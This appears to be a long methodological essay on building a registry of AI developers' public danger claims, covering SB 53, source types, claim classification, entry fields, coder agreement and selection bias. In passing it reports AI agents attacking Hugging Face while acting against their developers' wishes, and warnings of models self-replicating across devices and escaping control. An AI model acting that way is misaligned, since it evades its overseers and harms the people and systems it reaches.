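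California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the state's AI safety law SB 53, bars frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer "made in good faith" and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

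The rest of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), narrows the clause. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. Warnings about mass unemployment or a competitor's models fall outside this definition.

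Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face a penalty, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), so the maximum fine for one violation equals about twelve minutes of its revenue. The embarrassment of losing such a case would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

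As written, the clause covers exaggeration as well as understatement. But an executive who sincerely predicts a disaster on reasonable grounds doesn't break the law even if the disaster never comes, so a registry's verdict of "false" is not evidence of an offence. A company's own blog post clearly counts as the developer's words, but the act doesn't settle whether a remark on a podcast or an employee's personal post does.

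A company worried about the clause may find it safest to say less. It may also worry about lawsuits like one Moran mentions, in which advocacy groups allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A plaintiff trying to prove that a company knew of a danger could use the company's own warnings as evidence. These legal risks count somewhat against the view that danger claims are free advertising. They also mean that a company may issue fewer warnings because of legal advice rather than because it is less concerned.

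### Safety documents, company posts and testimony

Safety policies, system cards (the reports that developers publish with a new model) and risk reports have the advantage over other sources of appearing on a schedule. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a transparency report with every new frontier model and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, whether or not they are alarming. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that Congress go further and require a risk report at least every six months, with enough public evidence for readers to reach a conclusion similar to the company's. A compiler who works through these documents will find claims that nobody had a special reason to publicise.

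They are slow to read, and companies hedge them heavily, often by saying they "cannot rule out" a capability. Even defined terms can be disputed. In February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company rated a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

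Some of the most relevant documents are also not public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The state's public records law doesn't cover these summaries. New York will require similar confidential summaries from January 2027, according to Pao and colleagues. A registry of public statements can't include them, and its compilers should say so.

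Developers usually announce a new danger first in a company post, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. A compiler who waited for the system card would date some warnings weeks late. Posts vary a good deal in care. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a draft prospectus, it added little except that the share price was not yet set and that the post was not an offer of sale. Other posts are essays by a single research team.

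Testimony to Congress is unusual because knowingly lying in it is a crime. Written testimony is as polished as a company post, but answers to questions can be more revealing. Compilers should label written statements and answers separately, because an answer like Altman's about his biggest nightmare depends on what the senators ask.

### Chief executives in print and in speech

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, six weeks before the prospectus. In a passage Moran quotes, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He hedges as well, with "if" and "could", but he is recommending something costly to his own industry, and he gives a time scale and a reason. The prospectus lists possible harms to a business without needing to rank them or argue for any.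 Signed essays are therefore better evidence of what a chief executive expects.

They are also advocacy. A writer who wants a slowdown has reason to stress the dangers it would reduce, much as a lawyer has reason to list every danger. On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published another signed message. He named misuse, economic disruption and loss of control as risks and said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise belongs in a different kind of list, such as ControlAI's, because a registry of danger claims is for checking whether the risks were real, not whether he kept his word.

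Chief executives speak least carefully in interviews and podcasts, so many of the numbers come from there. At a conference in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. His forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code was also a spoken remark. Leaving out interviews would remove many of the entries that a compiler could judge. But an interviewer chooses the subject and often the terms, so the compiler should copy the question along with the answer.

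### Staff letters, posts and resignations

Two events from 2026 show how hard it is to decide when the view of an employee below the chief executive counts as the developer's claim.

In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter known as "Pacing the Frontier". It called for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. (The letter's name is easy to confuse with that of Amodei's essay, which came out two months later.) A call for tools can't turn out true or false, so only a sentence in the letter that asserts a danger would get an entry. It would get one entry, rather than one per signer or per company, because the signers agreed to a common text that some of them may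 have thought too strong or too weak. The number of signers is still worth recording because it shows that concern extends beyond a few well-known researchers, though it doesn't show what share of employees agree without the companies' staff totals.

The second event began in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, still an employee, replied that Coxon was right. Samuel Marks, who runs an oversight team at Anthropic, also agreed, but began his thread by saying that he was posting in a personal capacity. Nolan reports this disclaimer, but Axios quotes Marks's warning without it, so a compiler who relied on Axios might attribute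 his words to Anthropic.

An employee's statement should count as the developer's claim if the company published it, sent the employee to make it, or later repeated it in its own name. Seniority alone is not enough for employees who rank below officers such as the chief executive or chief scientist. Hubinger's estimate is therefore his own, even though his job is closely concerned with extinction risk and he wrote "we". Anthropic later made the weaker claim in its prospectus that people inside the company share the concern. That claim gets its own entry among the securities filings, without a percentage.

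One objection is that this lets a company's defenders point to employees' warnings if a disaster happens, and say those employees were speaking for themselves if nothing does. Publishing the staff results beside the company's solves this. The opposite objection is that staff posts are closer to what the leadership thinks, if Coxon is right that executives soften their language in public. But his account of private conversations is hard to check, and employees who aren't worried have little reason to post about it.

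SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, or to certain managers and colleagues. It doesn't mention social media posts. The warnings it protects most clearly are therefore ones the public may never read, although the Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

Resignation statements need a cut-off, because a danger claim has to come from inside a developer and someone who resigns is leaving. A workable rule is to count the announcement of the departure and nothing after it. Coxon's post would qualify, but his later interviews would not. Miles Brundage's 2025 prediction, which Taylor judged, would not qualify either, because Brundage had already left OpenAI. Speakers give something up to make resignation statements, which is some evidence of sincerity, but they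 may also be angry or may have seen only part of the company. The registry puts these statements on a separate level so that readers can discount them as they see fit.

### Leaks and paraphrase

A leaked memo can be franker than any other kind of source, but it is not a public statement, so it counts as a danger claim only if the company confirms or publishes it. Compilers can keep leaks in an appendix.

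Paraphrase is a more common problem, since a reporter's summary can change what somebody claimed. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that Altman called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". They quote only the last word directly. The reported remark means he would refuse to accept a 10% risk, not that he believes the risk is 10%, but a hurried compiler could easily enter it as a forecast.

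Press reports of Amodei's estimates also differ. In an article on the prospectus, Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI "destroys humanity" at between 10% and 25%. Mint reports that he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and that he meant outcomes ranging from destabilised societies to severe misuse, as well as existential threats. The two figures may come from different occasions. If they express the same belief, either Nolan's description is much too strong or Mint's is much too mild, and only Amodei's own words can settle which. His warning about a swarm of agents also needs checking against his own words, because Ortutay reports it without quotation marks.

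The compiler looks for the recording, transcript or original post before making an entry. If she finds one, she quotes the speaker's words from it and cites it. If she doesn't, she marks the entry second-hand, quotes the reporter's sentence and attributes it to the reporter by name. If the original turns up later, she adds it to the entry and leaves the earlier wording visible.

### A rule for the whole ladder

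Compilers should record claims from every rung, label each entry with its rung and the speaker's position at the time, and report a separate hit rate for each rung. Before searching, they should publish a dated list of the rungs that make up the headline count. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the result could pick a combination of rungs that gives one they prefer.

A reasonable headline count would include safety documents, company posts and testimony, signed essays, and interviews with a recording or transcript, since in all of these the company or one of its officers is speaking. It would exclude securities filings because their forecasts are nearly impossible to get wrong, and letters, staff posts and resignations because the company hasn't adopted them. It would also exclude second-hand entries because nobody can be sure of the wording. A compiler who mainly wants to know whether insiders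 are right about the danger might reasonably include staff posts, if she decides to do so before seeing the results.

Separate rates matter because the rungs produce very different numbers of claims. Suppose a registry has 60 risk factors from one company, each judged by whether the harm occurred, and 20 claims from its executives' essays and interviews. If 6 of the risk factors and 10 of the executives' claims came true, the separate hit rates are 10% and 50%, but the pooled rate is 16 out of 80, or 20%. If the company's lawyers then add another 60 risk factors and 6 of those come true, the pooled rate falls to 22 out of 140, or about 16%, even though the executives' rate is still 50%.

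## Which sentences count, and how to record them

After choosing speakers and documents, a compiler has to read the documents one sentence at a time, because a single essay by a chief executive can contain a forecast with a deadline, a worry without one, a policy proposal and a promise. Only the sentences that assert a danger get entries, and these differ too much for a single test to suit them all.

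### Eight kinds of claim

Compilers can score four kinds of danger claim, meaning that they can write resolution criteria and later reach a verdict.

- Dated forecast. Dario Amodei thinks AI will displace half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. The deadline is therefore January 2031.
- Conditional warning. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small AI models would be able to copy themselves from device to device on their own by the end of the year if they kept improving at their historical rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. A compiler scores a claim like this only if the condition is met. If small models stop improving, she sets it aside as neither true nor false.
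- Statement about a present capability. Anthropic also said that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model) could already do many of the separate tasks that self-replication requires, as Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate* reported. Outside researchers can test this by running the models.
- Announcement that a threshold is met. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. The company's own policy defines the term, so a compiler can compare the model with the definition, if the company publishes enough evidence.

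She records the other four kinds but doesn't score them.

- Undated forecast. Amodei wrote in June 2026, after discussing the cyber risks of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, that "biological risks may soon follow". A forecast without a deadline can come true but can never fail, so scoring these would only ever add hits.
- "Cannot rule out" statement. OpenAI's August 2026 sentence about Astra is the best-known recent example.
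- Action that implies danger. In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 and held back the full one, citing concerns about malicious use. It then released larger versions in stages until November. Holding back a model isn't a statement, so the entry goes to the announcement that explained the decision, and the compiler notes the action beside it.
- Bare statement of concern. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It is a call for action, but the signers take it for granted that the risk exists, and that is the assertion the compiler records. Nothing short of extinction could settle it.

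Conditional warnings often have to move to the unscored group. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the damage from rogue AI would keep increasing "if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails". He gave no date, but the word "necessary" is a bigger problem. Anyone can decide afterward whether the guardrails were sufficient based on whether a disaster happened, so no outcome would count against the warning.

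A compiler should treat a claim as undated if it gives an earliest date but no latest one. For example, Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the powerful AI whose risks he describes could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further out.

The kind of claim a company can make also depends on its policy. OpenAI has a Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so it could announce that Astra had reached it. In May 2025 Anthropic had no cyber threshold, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed cyber operations only as a capability that needed further investigation. If both companies had built the same model that month, OpenAI could have announced that it had reached a threshold, while Anthropic could only have described what the model did. If one company has more threshold announcements in the registry, the difference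 may simply reflect how it wrote its policy.

### "Cannot rule out"

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stronger protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for its earlier models, that the model could help people make weapons of mass destruction. It had not concluded that the model could do so, though the announcement is easy to read that way.

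Anthropic's policy at the time explains why it acted without knowing whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. To keep the lighter ASL-2 safeguards, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it couldn't, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would therefore have applied ASL-3 both to a model that it knew had crossed the threshold and to one that it was unsure about. Recording the Opus 4 announcement as "threshold met" would report a finding that Anthropic had not made.

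The policy also did not require Anthropic to resolve the uncertainty later. The follow-up assessment it called for concerned whether the model needed the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, so Anthropic could leave open indefinitely whether Opus 4 had passed the lower threshold.

A statement that a company can't "rule out" a danger can also refer to the result of a specific test. Anthropic said that to rule out its thresholds for AI that automates AI research, it would be enough to show that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. If a model could do them, this easy check would no longer rule the thresholds out, and the company would start testing for the full threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. In the meantime, it might truthfully say that it couldn't rule out the threshold for a model that was nowhere near it. So the compiler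 should note which test failed to rule out the threshold, if the company says.

OpenAI's case looks different because its "cannot rule out" statement of 7 August was followed 25 days later by Astra's Critical designation. The August statement described only what OpenAI knew at the time, so the designation is not a reason to mark it true. The September announcement is a separate claim and gets its own entry, linked to the earlier one.

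The August sentence could in principle be refuted by evidence that OpenAI had test results that day ruling the capability out, or had run no tests at all. Such evidence would be in internal documents that outsiders rarely see. Later events are almost no help in checking this kind of claim, so it belongs in the unscored group even when the outcome is as clear as Astra's was.

A compiler can still count what happened after each statement. Suppose a registry holds 12 "cannot rule out" statements. Within a year, developers announce that 3 of the models have met the threshold and 1 has not, and say nothing more about the other 8. Marking every statement true gives a score of 100%. Treating the statements as forecasts that the models would meet the threshold gives 25% (3 of 12), or 75% (3 of 4) if the 8 unresolved cases are left out. The counts of 3, 1 and 8 are more informative than any of these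 percentages. They might eventually show whether the phrase is a useful early warning or a stock response that companies give when their tests can no longer settle the question.

### The fields of an entry

Each entry has ten fields, and the compiler fills in every one, writing "none" where the speaker gave nothing. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the speaker gave no probability or the compiler forgot to copy it. The table shows an entry for a warning that is still open, that AI agents could take over the internet.

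| Field | What goes in it | Amodei's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Whoever made the claim | Dario Amodei |
| Role | Position on that day | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| Source type | The rung of the source | Signed essay, on his own website |
| Date | First publication | 12 September 2026 |
| Exact words | The full sentence, plus any that it depends on | Core: "such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet" |
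| Harm | What would happen, in the speaker's terms | Takeover of the entire internet with a persistent botnet |
| Horizon | The speaker's phrase and the calendar dates | "in 6–12 months", so 12 March to 12 September 2027 |
| Hedge | Words that weaken the claim | "it's my worry"; "could" |
| Condition | What must be the case first | A swarm more capable than July's and about as misaligned |
| Stated probability | Only a number that the speaker gave | None |

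Amodei's website gives the date only as "September 2026", so a more precise date required a second source. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026), published on the morning of 12 September, quoted the full sentence.

The condition comes from the words "such a swarm". In the previous sentence, Amodei discusses the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and imagines a swarm that is more capable but similarly misaligned, meaning about as prone to act against its developers' wishes. If a compiler copied only the famous sentence, a reader would take "such a swarm" to mean any swarm.

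The sentence opens with "Given the accelerating rate of AI capability development", which is harder to classify. If this is a condition, the claim would lapse if progress slowed, and some developers have since paused training. It reads more naturally as Amodei's reason for the worry, because he states the acceleration as a fact elsewhere in the essay. It is probably better to leave the phrase out of the condition field and mention the conditional reading in a note.

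The harm field is the weakest part. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that "the more useful question is what 'take over' means operationally". Botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices under common control, already exist at some size, and Amodei didn't define how much of the internet one would have to hold to count as a takeover. The compiler copies his phrase anyway and defines it in the resolution criteria, where readers can see that the definition is hers.

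### Why the original wording matters

Amodei's text settles a question that the press reports left open. *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports his warning that unless the industry slowed down, AI could within six to 12 months be capable of "leading a swarm" that could take over the internet. In his text, the agents themselves are the swarm, and no AI leads them. He also didn't make that part of the sentence conditional on a slowdown. Adding the condition would let a slowdown excuse the forecast if it failed.

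Sabin left out "capable" and reported that a swarm could take over the internet in the next six to 12 months, which is closer to a forecast of an attack than of an ability. Franzen wrote "within half a year" in his opening paragraph, omitting the later end of the range, although he quoted the sentence correctly further down. None of these versions is bad journalism, but each would produce a different entry and perhaps a different verdict.

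Paraphrasing can also change a forecast's deadline. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Fortune reported six to nine months, which moves the deadline from September to December 2025. The Council publishes a transcript, so nobody needs to rely on a paraphrase.

### Compound sentences

Besides the takeover, Amodei's sentence includes two other claims, that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and that it would keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails. A compiler splits a sentence wherever one part could come true and another fail. An AI swarm might gain control of the internet and do little damage with it, so the takeover and the damage need separate entries, and the growth in damage needs a third.

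Each new entry includes only the dates, hedges and conditions that the speaker attached to that part of the statement. The guardrails condition therefore belongs to the third entry, not the takeover entry. The damage entry is conditional on the takeover, because Amodei gave the dollar figure in brackets as a consequence of it. If no takeover occurs, the compiler sets the damage entry aside.

This strictness can give odd results. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already cause many billions in damage, and that they would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. Suppose a swarm compromised those providers in the summer of 2027 and caused $300 billion in damage. Most people would say that Amodei had been right. But the swarm would not have taken over the entire internet, so the takeover entry would probably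 be false and the damage entry would lapse. The compiler shouldn't rewrite Amodei's sentence to prevent this, but while the claim is still open she can add a note that such a near miss is possible.

Phrases joined by "and" don't always need separate entries. "With a persistent botnet" describes the means of the takeover, so it stays in the same entry. Lists of synonyms or examples also stay together, unless the speaker claims that each item will happen. All the entries from one sentence share a statement number, so that readers can count statements as well as entries. Counting only entries would give too much weight to speakers who use long sentences.

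Some statements can't be scored. Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm "could have caused catastrophic damage" in July. No later evidence would settle this, because the event didn't take place. The compiler records it as a statement of concern.

### Repeats, revisions and related claims

When a speaker repeats an earlier claim with the same harm, condition and deadline, the compiler adds the new date and source to the existing entry. If each repetition became a new entry, a claim that an executive made in 15 interviews would count 15 times in the hit rate.

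The registry has to record each deadline as a calendar date, because "within five years" means a later date each time someone repeats it. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI may eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which gives a deadline in 2030. When Fortune reported the forecast in January 2026, it was still "within five years", which now meant January 2031. The second statement is therefore a revision and gets its own entry, linked to the first. The first entry stays in the registry and falls due in 2030, because if each new version replaced the last, a forecast repeated every January would never reach its deadline.

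A later, vaguer statement doesn't cancel a dated one. In 2023, Amodei gave the Senate a bioweapons warning with a deadline. A month before that deadline, he made a remark about biological risks that set no date. The compiler links the two and still judges the 2023 warning at its deadline.

Anthropic's post of 12 October 2026 is more loosely connected to Amodei's September warning, which it "fleshed out", according to the Otago Daily Times. Anthropic described AI that could build a botnet by hijacking cheap internet-connected devices, resist removal and perhaps break into data centres. It also answered a common objection to his essay, that AI models are too big to move around easily and need more computing power than a botnet can supply. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had told Sabin that the cost of computing was "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

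The October claim nevertheless has a different speaker, a narrower harm (copying itself between devices rather than taking over the internet), an earlier deadline and an explicit condition. It gets its own entry with a link marked "related". If small models are copying themselves between smart ovens by the end of 2026, that will confirm the October claim and leave the September one undecided. If no model can do so by then, the October claim has failed, provided small models kept improving at the same rate, but the deadline for Amodei's September claim will still be more than eight months away.

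The compiler also records the experiments Anthropic reported in the post as statements about present capabilities. According to The Straits Times, the small models could do the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models managed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. The compiler includes those test conditions in the entry. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the post showed signs of "vendor exaggeration", and omitting the conditions would make the claim more open to that criticism.

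### "Could" and other hedges

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought it made sense to treat Anthropic's October post as more of a hypothetical than a prediction. Press reports don't settle the question, because the Otago Daily Times reported that the models "could" reach the necessary capability by the end of 2026, while The Straits Times reported that they "would" be able to replicate. Until the compiler has checked which verb Anthropic used, this difference shows only that the reporters worded the claim differently.

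The compiler copies the original verb into the hedge field without converting it to a probability, because the speaker's score would then depend on her guess about what the verb meant. Suppose a speaker makes 20 claims with "could", and 4 of them come true. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between its probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If the compiler decides that "could" means 20%, the speaker's average score is 0.16. If she decides it means 80%, the average is 0.52 for the same claims and outcomes.

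Borrowing a number from elsewhere is just as bad. Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" was about AI as a whole, not botnets. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also gives a reason to expect few such numbers from him. He rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. But the compiler shouldn't use this general view to add conditions to his claims, because a warning with an unstated "unless people choose well" could never be false.

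Where a speaker does give a probability, she copies it as stated. Hubinger's "more than 10%" stays "more than 10%" and doesn't become 10%.

Compilers can group claims by how certain their wording is, without assigning probabilities. Claims with "will" or "is" go in one group, those with "likely" or "expect" in another, and those with "could", "may" or "might" in a third. A hit rate for each group lets readers see whether developers' "will" claims come true more often than their "could" claims.

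"Could" also has two meanings. In "this model could write a working virus", it describes an ability, which someone can test. In "AI could cause a recession", it means only that the event is possible. In Amodei's phrase "could be capable", "could" expresses possibility and "capable" refers to an ability. The compiler will try to test the ability and will record "could" in the hedge field, so that if the claim fails, readers can see he never said it was certain.

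### Whether two people would make the same choices

All these rules depend on judgement, so two people, called coders, should apply them separately to the same sentences before work on the registry starts. Suppose both coders read the same 100 sentences from developers' documents and decide which are danger claims. Both include the same 30 and exclude the same 50. Of the other 20, each coder includes 10 that the other leaves out.

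They agree on 80 sentences out of 100, or 0.80. Some of that agreement would have happened anyway. Each coder included 40 sentences and excluded 60. If they had picked their sentences at random in those proportions, both would have included a sentence 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the time, and both would have excluded it 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the time. The chance agreement is therefore 0.52. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually achieved:

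(0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.58 is mediocre. The inclusion rule leaves too much to each coder's judgment.

The correction for chance matters most when danger claims are rare, as they are in most company documents. Suppose that each coder includes only 5 of the 100 sentences, and that they have 2 in common. They agree on 94 sentences, but most of those are clearly not warnings. Coders who included so few would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.37.

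In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) used this method on American annual reports. They took 495 sentences about AI from the filings of 50 companies and dropped section headers and vague remarks such as "we use AI", which left 444. Two of the researchers then independently labelled each sentence using a shared guide, looking at neighbouring sentences where necessary, and settled disagreements by discussion.

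| Kind of risk | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 90% | 0.80 |
| Competitive | 82% | 0.60 |
| Reputational | 95.5% | 0.75 |
| Societal | 93% | 0.82 |

Reputational risk was the rarest category and had the highest raw agreement, but only the third-highest kappa. The coders found competitive risk the hardest to identify consistently.

The study is a good precedent for the method, but coders of danger claims should expect lower agreement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sorted sentences by subject, and it is usually easier to see that a sentence is about lawsuits than to decide whether "may soon follow" counts as a forecast. Two of the study's authors also did the coding, and they presumably understood the guide better than a newcomer would. They found no sentence about dangerous AI capabilities in any of the 50 companies' filings, so the study offers no direct evidence of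 how well people agree on this registry's subject.

Compilers need one kappa for whether to include a sentence and another for how to classify it, since two coders can agree that a sentence is a warning and disagree about whether it is conditional. Compilers calculate both before the coders discuss their disagreements, because afterwards they will agree on nearly everything.

Kappa also doesn't show the direction of a disagreement. If one coder had included all 20 of the disputed sentences in the first example and the other none, kappa would have been 0.60, slightly higher than before. But one coder would have listed 50 danger claims and the other 30, a clear sign that they understood the rule differently. The compilers should therefore publish the counts along with kappa, read the disputed sentences to find the cause, and rewrite the rule. The coders should then apply the new rule to 100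 new sentences, because on the old ones they would partly be remembering what they had agreed.

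## How selection distorts the record, and how to collect against it

Two coders can agree on every sentence they read and still produce a misleading registry if the selection of those sentences was biased. If failed warnings are easier or harder to find than warnings that came true, the hit rate will be wrong however carefully the compilers record and judge each entry. A short formula gives the size of the error.

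### The formula

Suppose developers make some number N of danger claims, and a share p of them come true. Let a be the chance that a compiler lists a claim that came true, and b the chance that he lists one that didn't. His list will contain about N × p × a true claims and N × (1 − p) × b false ones. The hit rate on the list is the number of true claims divided by the total, and N cancels out:

listed hit rate = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

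Suppose 40 of 100 claims came true, so the correct hit rate is 40%. A critic looking for failed predictions lists a tenth of the true claims and half of the false ones (a = 0.1, b = 0.5). His list has 4 true claims and 30 false ones, a hit rate of 12%. A company compiling its own record does the opposite (a = 0.5, b = 0.1) and lists 20 true claims and 6 false ones, a hit rate of 77%. Every quotation on both lists is genuine and every verdict is correct, so checking either list line by line would turn up no errors.

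Only the ratio of a to b matters. Of the 100 claims, 40 are true and 60 are false, or 0.67 true claims for each false one. On a list, that figure is multiplied by a/b, which is 0.2 for the critic and 5 for the company. A compiler who catches just 5% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones will on average get the correct share of true claims, 40%, though with so few claims luck plays a large part. One who catches 90% of the true claims and 45% of the false ones has a far more complete list, but the share of true claims on it is 57%.

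A longer list doesn't help either. If the critic applied the same habits to 1,000 claims, he would list 340 of them, still show 12%, and probably persuade more people.

A reader who knew a/b could calculate the true rate from the listed one. The ratio is usually unknown, but she can try plausible values. If a list shows 50%, and she thinks neither kind of claim was more than twice as likely as the other to be listed, she can put the true rate between 33% and 67%. A range like that may be the most anyone can get from a list with no written inclusion rule. A list that excludes successes by rule, as Keenable's does, shows 0% whatever the true rate is, because a is zero.

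### Habits that lower the hit rate

Failed forecasts are memorable, particularly those with a number and a date, because journalists can mock them when the date passes. Journalists have no similar reason to revisit a warning that came true, for example about a rise in automated phishing. A registry compiled from memory or from humorous articles will therefore include too many failed forecasts.

Some collectors pick claims because they expect them to fail. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, saves statements he thinks will age badly and returns to them later under the heading "claim chowder". In March 2025 he put Amodei's forecast about AI writing code on his calendar, "suspecting it would make for a laugh" a year later. When the date came, he conceded in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI may well have generated 90% of the lines of code being written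 that day, and that Amodei was wrong only in being too facile, because much of that code was for software people would never have written by hand.

Gruber saved the forecast before he knew the outcome, so it would count as a prospective entry. Recording a claim early prevents a compiler from choosing it because of how it turned out, but not from choosing it because of a hunch about how it will turn out. If his hunches are any good, the result is the critic's list again, assembled a year in advance. (The remark also shows how a late verdict can flatter a claim, since Amodei's deadline had passed six months earlier.)

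Fact-checking organisations have similar habits. According to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), FactCheck.org typically stops work on a claim once it appears to be true. The Washington Post's database of Donald Trump's statements as president includes only those its staff judged false or misleading. Both policies make sense for an organisation that exists to correct falsehoods, but they make *a* in the formula very small or zero, so such a collection is unsuitable for estimating how often a politician tells the truth.

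### Habits that raise it

Warnings that precede a disaster are memorable too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, anyone looking for people who had foreseen such an attack could find them. As with the van driver's conviction, searching backwards from an event is almost guaranteed to find matches.

Deleted posts also usually inflate the hit rate, because speakers have a motive to remove warnings that have become embarrassing and pin those that came true. A compiler who searches in 2028 for claims made in 2026 will find only what survived. Possible exceptions are the periods before a share sale or during a lawsuit, when lawyers may want accurate warnings removed too.

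Companies also choose which findings to publish. A test that finds a dangerous ability makes an interesting post, while one that finds nothing may get one line in a system card. Announcements about present capabilities will therefore come mostly from tests with positive results, and most of these announcements should be true. But a company might also withhold its most alarming result for fear of regulators, which would keep a true claim out of the record.

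This bias differs from the others because an unpublished finding is not a danger claim. Even a thorough search of public documents won't find it, and p in the formula is already the share of true claims among those the company decided to make. A compiler can reduce the problem, but not remove it, by relying on documents that companies have to publish on a schedule, whatever the results.

### Habits that can push either way

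Press coverage favours striking claims. A compiler who searches news archives will find many reports of the warning that AI could take over the internet but will miss a cautious paragraph on page 60 of a risk report. The most dramatic claims seem less likely to come true, because they predict larger harms sooner. If so, press searches lower the hit rate. After an incident the effect may reverse, because reporters then look for people who warned of it, so two compilers who search the same archive in different months could get quite different records. Fact-checkers sometimes build a preference for striking claims into their rules. According to Markowitz and colleagues, one question PolitiFact asks before it checks a statement is whether people are likely to pass it on and repeat it.

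Prominent people and frequent speakers tend to be over-represented in a list of statements. *Partisan Targets of Media Fact-checking* (Farnsworth and Lichter, 2019), a study of two fact-checking organisations, found that members of Congress with more than one statement checked were disproportionately party leaders or likely presidential candidates. PolitiFact said it had checked so many of Trump's statements during the 2016 primaries because he had made himself more available on television and taken part in more debates than the leading Democrats. In Keenable's collection, nine of the 30 people account for 23 of the 44 statements.

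Suppose one developer makes 50 danger claims and 10 come true, while another makes 5 and 4 come true. The pooled hit rate is 14 out of 55, or 25%, which mostly reflects the first developer's record. A developer that makes many claims can raise or lower the pooled rate, depending on its accuracy, so the registry should show each developer separately. A third developer that made no claims has no entries and no recorded failures, even if its own model causes the next incident.

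Repeated claims have a similar effect unless compilers merge them into one entry, and they can be hard to recognise when reworded. In the Hamilton College study described below, Henry Paulson, then the US Treasury Secretary, scored well, getting 16 of 22 predictions right. The students who scored him noted that many of the 22 expressed the same sentiment in different words, so his score may count one correct forecast several times.

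### What fact-checkers' choices show

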